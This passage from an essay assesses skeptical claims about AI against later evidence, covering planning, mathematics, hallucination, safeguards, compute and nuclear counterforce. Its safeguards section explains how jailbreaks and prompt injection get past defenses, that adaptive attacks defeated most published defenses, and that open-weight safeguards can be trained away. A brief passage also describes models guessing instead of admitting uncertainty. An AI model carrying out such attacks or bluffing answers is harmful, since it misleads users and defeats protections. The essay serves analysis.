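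In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. Their block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the older test. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers, allowed no outside tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. For comparison, they ran the planner Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

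| Planner | Solved out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini often recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random names, but this cannot explain much of its score, because it got as many problems wrong in the four puzzle types it recognized as in the four it didn't (seven each).

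The verdict that language models cannot plan was therefore refuted within about two years. Part of it still holds, since a language model's plans are not guaranteed to work. Kambhampati's advice has held up much better than the verdict. Both the joint paper and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommended pairing a model that suggests ideas with a reliable program that checks them.

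*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail with eight (255 moves). As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The paper suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

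Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. He had three objections:

- In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but Apple counted these cases as failures.
- Writing out a Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for more than 12 disks.
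- When he asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

The objection about the boat is correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The token limit doesn't explain a failure at eight disks, because 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. The program he asked them for shows that they could produce the method, which many textbooks contain, whereas Apple had asked them to carry it out move by move. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time, but it solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left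 out the impossible ones.

That November Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move they asked a small model several times, showing it only what it needed for that step, and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

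1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, a three-vote lead gives a 34 percent chance of finishing without a mistake, and a four-vote lead gives a 99 percent chance.

The researchers had split the task into steps themselves, so their result is not evidence that a model can plan. But it does refute the claim that compounding errors must defeat any long chain of steps. The voting, like the Eastport group's battle groups, helps only if errors are mostly independent. That is a reasonable hope when the task is moving a pile of disks, but much less so when an enemy is looking for a question that every voter will get wrong.

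### New mathematics

In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a new test of research-level mathematics, and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. This was a reasonable forecast from someone who was using the models himself. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) remembers language models as "toys" for serious mathematics in 2024, and uses the phrase "holy god" to sum up early 2026.

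On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000, a success rate of 9 percent. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

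On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

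Less famous problems have also been resolved quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) notes that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce new mathematics. How much they can do without mathematicians is less clear. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work, while OpenAI's model solved its problems with much less help. AI also cannot always explain what it has proved. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

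### A proof that models must hallucinate

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. In most other subjects a model can state something false and nobody notices, which people call a hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no language model can avoid this entirely. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument:

1. Treat a language model as a computer program that answers every question. Put all the models in a list, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The list may be endless.
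2. List all possible questions as Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on.
3. Now invent a set of true answers. Let the true answer to Q₁ be something M₁ does not say, the true answer to Q₂ something neither M₁ nor M₂ says, and continue in the same way.
4. M₁ is then wrong about every question, M₂ about every question from Q₂ onward, and every other model about infinitely many.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions favor the skeptic. It defines the true answers after the models are specified, so it shows that the models would fail in some possible world, but not how often they fail in ours. It also requires an answer to every question and counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the true answer. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure could avoid stating falsehoods but would still hallucinate by this definition.

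Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that much hallucination comes from how developers score their models. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank rewards guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75 percent, the penalty is three points.

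The theorem applies equally to every model, so it can't explain why they differ so much. In the fall of 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of them and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent. This rate doesn't measure how much each model knows. A model that gets 80 percent of all questions right and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives wrong answers to about 12 percent of all questions.

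Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce models' errors. According to *HalluWorld* (2026), it cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors about things it could read directly from 3.7 to 1.7 percent, but raised its errors about causes and effects from 20.1 to 25.2 percent. *TuringSpace* (2026) found that when models started a visual puzzle from a wrong belief, invented observations rose from 58 percent with the shortest reasoning to 85 percent with the longest, as the models produced support for the belief instead of checking the screen. Harder puzzles may cause both the longer reasoning and the invented observations. In either case, this is a weakness of present models, and no theorem shows that it must persist.

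### Safeguards against determined misuse

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, and add filters to block what the training misses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these safeguards. Prompt injection is a related attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be fully preventable, and OpenAI said much the same that month. OpenAI's admission deserves extra weight because the company sells products exposed to this attack.

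The technical reason is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. The strategic reason is that attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defenses, and for most of these the designers had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks tailored to each defense got through most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The designers had committed York's fallacy of the last move by failing to account for how attackers would respond to their defenses.

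An attacker can also keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

People who think useful safeguards are feasible point to how much harder the attacks have become. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters, and 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the protected model. Four of the participants passed all eight levels of the challenge. Late that year, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that its experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

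The judgment that AI safeguards cannot be perfect still holds, as does the same judgment about missile shields, but a weaker defense may be worth having in both cases. Unlike the designers of a missile shield, AI companies see thousands of real attacks and can repair the system after each one. Parnas thought software could become trustworthy only in this way. Companies lose this advantage with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to remove the safeguards, because the developer cannot recall them.

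### Data, money and energy

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text to train on before 2026. Two years later they revised the estimate to between 2026 and 2032. The stock of human writing does grow slowly, but developers partly got around this limit by having models attempt problems in mathematics and programming and learn from the attempts that a checking program accepted. Kambhampati and colleagues had ruled out self-improvement by a model that judges its own work, but their objection does not apply to an outside checker. This method works best in fields where answers are easy to check.

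Neil Thompson and colleagues found in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that the computing required for image recognition had grown with roughly the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computing (2⁹ = 512). In 2021 they estimated that cutting the error rate on a standard test to 5 percent would cost $100 billion, and warned that progress along these lines was becoming unsustainable.

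Their cost curve was a fair reading of the data, but like Bohr in 1939, they underestimated how much people would spend. By 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers to build systems that do far more than label pictures. Using a model can also be cheap even when training it was expensive. Leech and his co-authors estimated very roughly that the computing for each of OpenAI's 372 results cost $100 to $1,000.

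Electricity may still limit how large AI training runs can get. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power supply and other constraints would allow runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, a forecast that nobody can fully check yet. Energy use is already a decisive reason not to use a language model where a more efficient program does the job. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an ordinary planning program often needs only seconds on a single processor core, while a language model uses orders of magnitude more energy.

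### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once could attack without fear of retaliation. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to keep the enemy from launching on warning, and find and destroy every missile submarine and mobile launcher within minutes. The version published by the Foundation for American Innovation calls such a strike nearly impossible today, partly because the attacker doesn't know where all the targets are.

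An attacker hunting submarines has to be nearly perfect, as a defender does with a missile shield, because one surviving submarine is enough to retaliate. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it has a 35 percent chance of finding all ten, the same as a shield's chance of stopping ten warheads at 90 percent each.

Some writers expect AI to change this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, warns that systems able to locate submerged submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it can retaliate. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale goes further, arguing that AI-assisted research could make it practical to find submarines and mobile missiles, aim more precisely, and shoot down any surviving missiles the enemy launched.

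AI could help detect submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Averaging N independent readings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N, so a signal 100 times weaker than the noise would need about 10,000 readings to match it. But the submarine moves while the sensors collect those readings, and AI does not change how far light and radio waves travel through water. O'Hanlon doubted that the oceans would become transparent because that range is so limited.

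The attacker also has to keep track of a submarine after finding it. Suppose a nuclear warhead destroys any submarine within 5 km. If the attacker loses track of a submarine moving at 5 knots, it could be anywhere within 9 km after an hour, an area that three or four warheads could cover. After a day the radius is 222 km, and covering that area would take (222/5)², or about 2,000, warheads.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. They are visible from above, and AI is good at searching satellite pictures. Even so, a truck driving at 40 km an hour can travel 20 km while an ICBM is in flight. With the same 5 km radius, an attacker would need 16 warheads to cover every place the truck might reach. Roads narrow the search, and an attacker who could redirect warheads in flight would need fewer.

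Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, because of physical and practical obstacles and because the other side would respond. A country that feared better sensors could build more launchers, hide them in tunnels or send out decoys, and AI could help it do this well. Their case is stronger for the near future, since an attacker would have to trust a system that nobody could fully test. The case for a longer-term danger depends on sensors that do not exist yet, so any judgment about it is partly extrapolation.

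Telling warheads from decoys faces a stricter limit. Suppose a warhead is inside one of ten balloons, and all ten look identical to every sensor. No program can do better than one guess in ten, because the readings contain no information about which balloon to choose. This limit is as certain as Shannon's proof about the one-time pad, but it also depends on a condition that people may fail to meet. A balloon with a warhead inside might wobble or cool a little differently, and hopes that AI will help Golden Dome identify warheads depend on it detecting such differences. But the defender has few examples to learn from, while an attacker can use AI to test its own balloons before launch and remove the differences it finds.

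### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare advanced AI with the atomic bomb. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* leaves AI out of its main list of overpromised weapons because Lin considers AI a qualitatively different kind of technology.

Kambhampati's and Pickering's mistakes look alike. Both measured the machines of their time correctly but expected too little improvement. Companies also test their strongest AI models in secret before releasing them, so outsiders judge AI with incomplete information, as they did with stealth.

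Claims about AI are tested much faster and more publicly than claims about military technologies. Lawsen needed a few days and a small budget to answer Apple's claim, whereas Lockheed's critics would have needed a secret radar range to test theirs. AI skeptics also never persuaded investors to stop funding the work, so there are fewer unrecorded cases in which a skeptical judgment ended the research that would have disproved it.

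AI is also far more general than a missile. Better gyroscopes did nothing for stealth, but a single new language model can be better than earlier ones at planning, algebra and programming. Claims about what AI cannot do therefore tend to be refuted in groups, and ten refuted claims may reflect only one or two underlying errors. Counting them as ten separate errors would overstate how wrong the skeptics were.

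Many of the claims also lack a stated requirement. A test can show whether an ICBM lands within five miles of its target, but people don't agree on what counts as reasoning. A skeptic can always reply that the model only imitates reasoning, as Taube might have said of chess, and an enthusiast can present a high score on one test as proof. Corrêa's comparison can settle some questions because it uses a fixed list of problems and a program that checks the plans.

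Most of the refuted claims about AI concerned tasks without an opponent, such as planning and proving theorems. An open problem in mathematics does not get harder when a model improves. The record on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can resist jailbreaks or detect submarines, where people are trying to defeat the system.

Optimists about AI have a poor record too. Around 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. A program settled a well-known question in algebra in 1996, but nothing of the rank of the Riemann hypothesis followed until 2026. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work led to today's models, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within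 five years, or perhaps ten, but nine years later hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil withdrew the claim. Anyone who then decided to ignore OpenAI's announcements about mathematics turned out to be wrong within a year.
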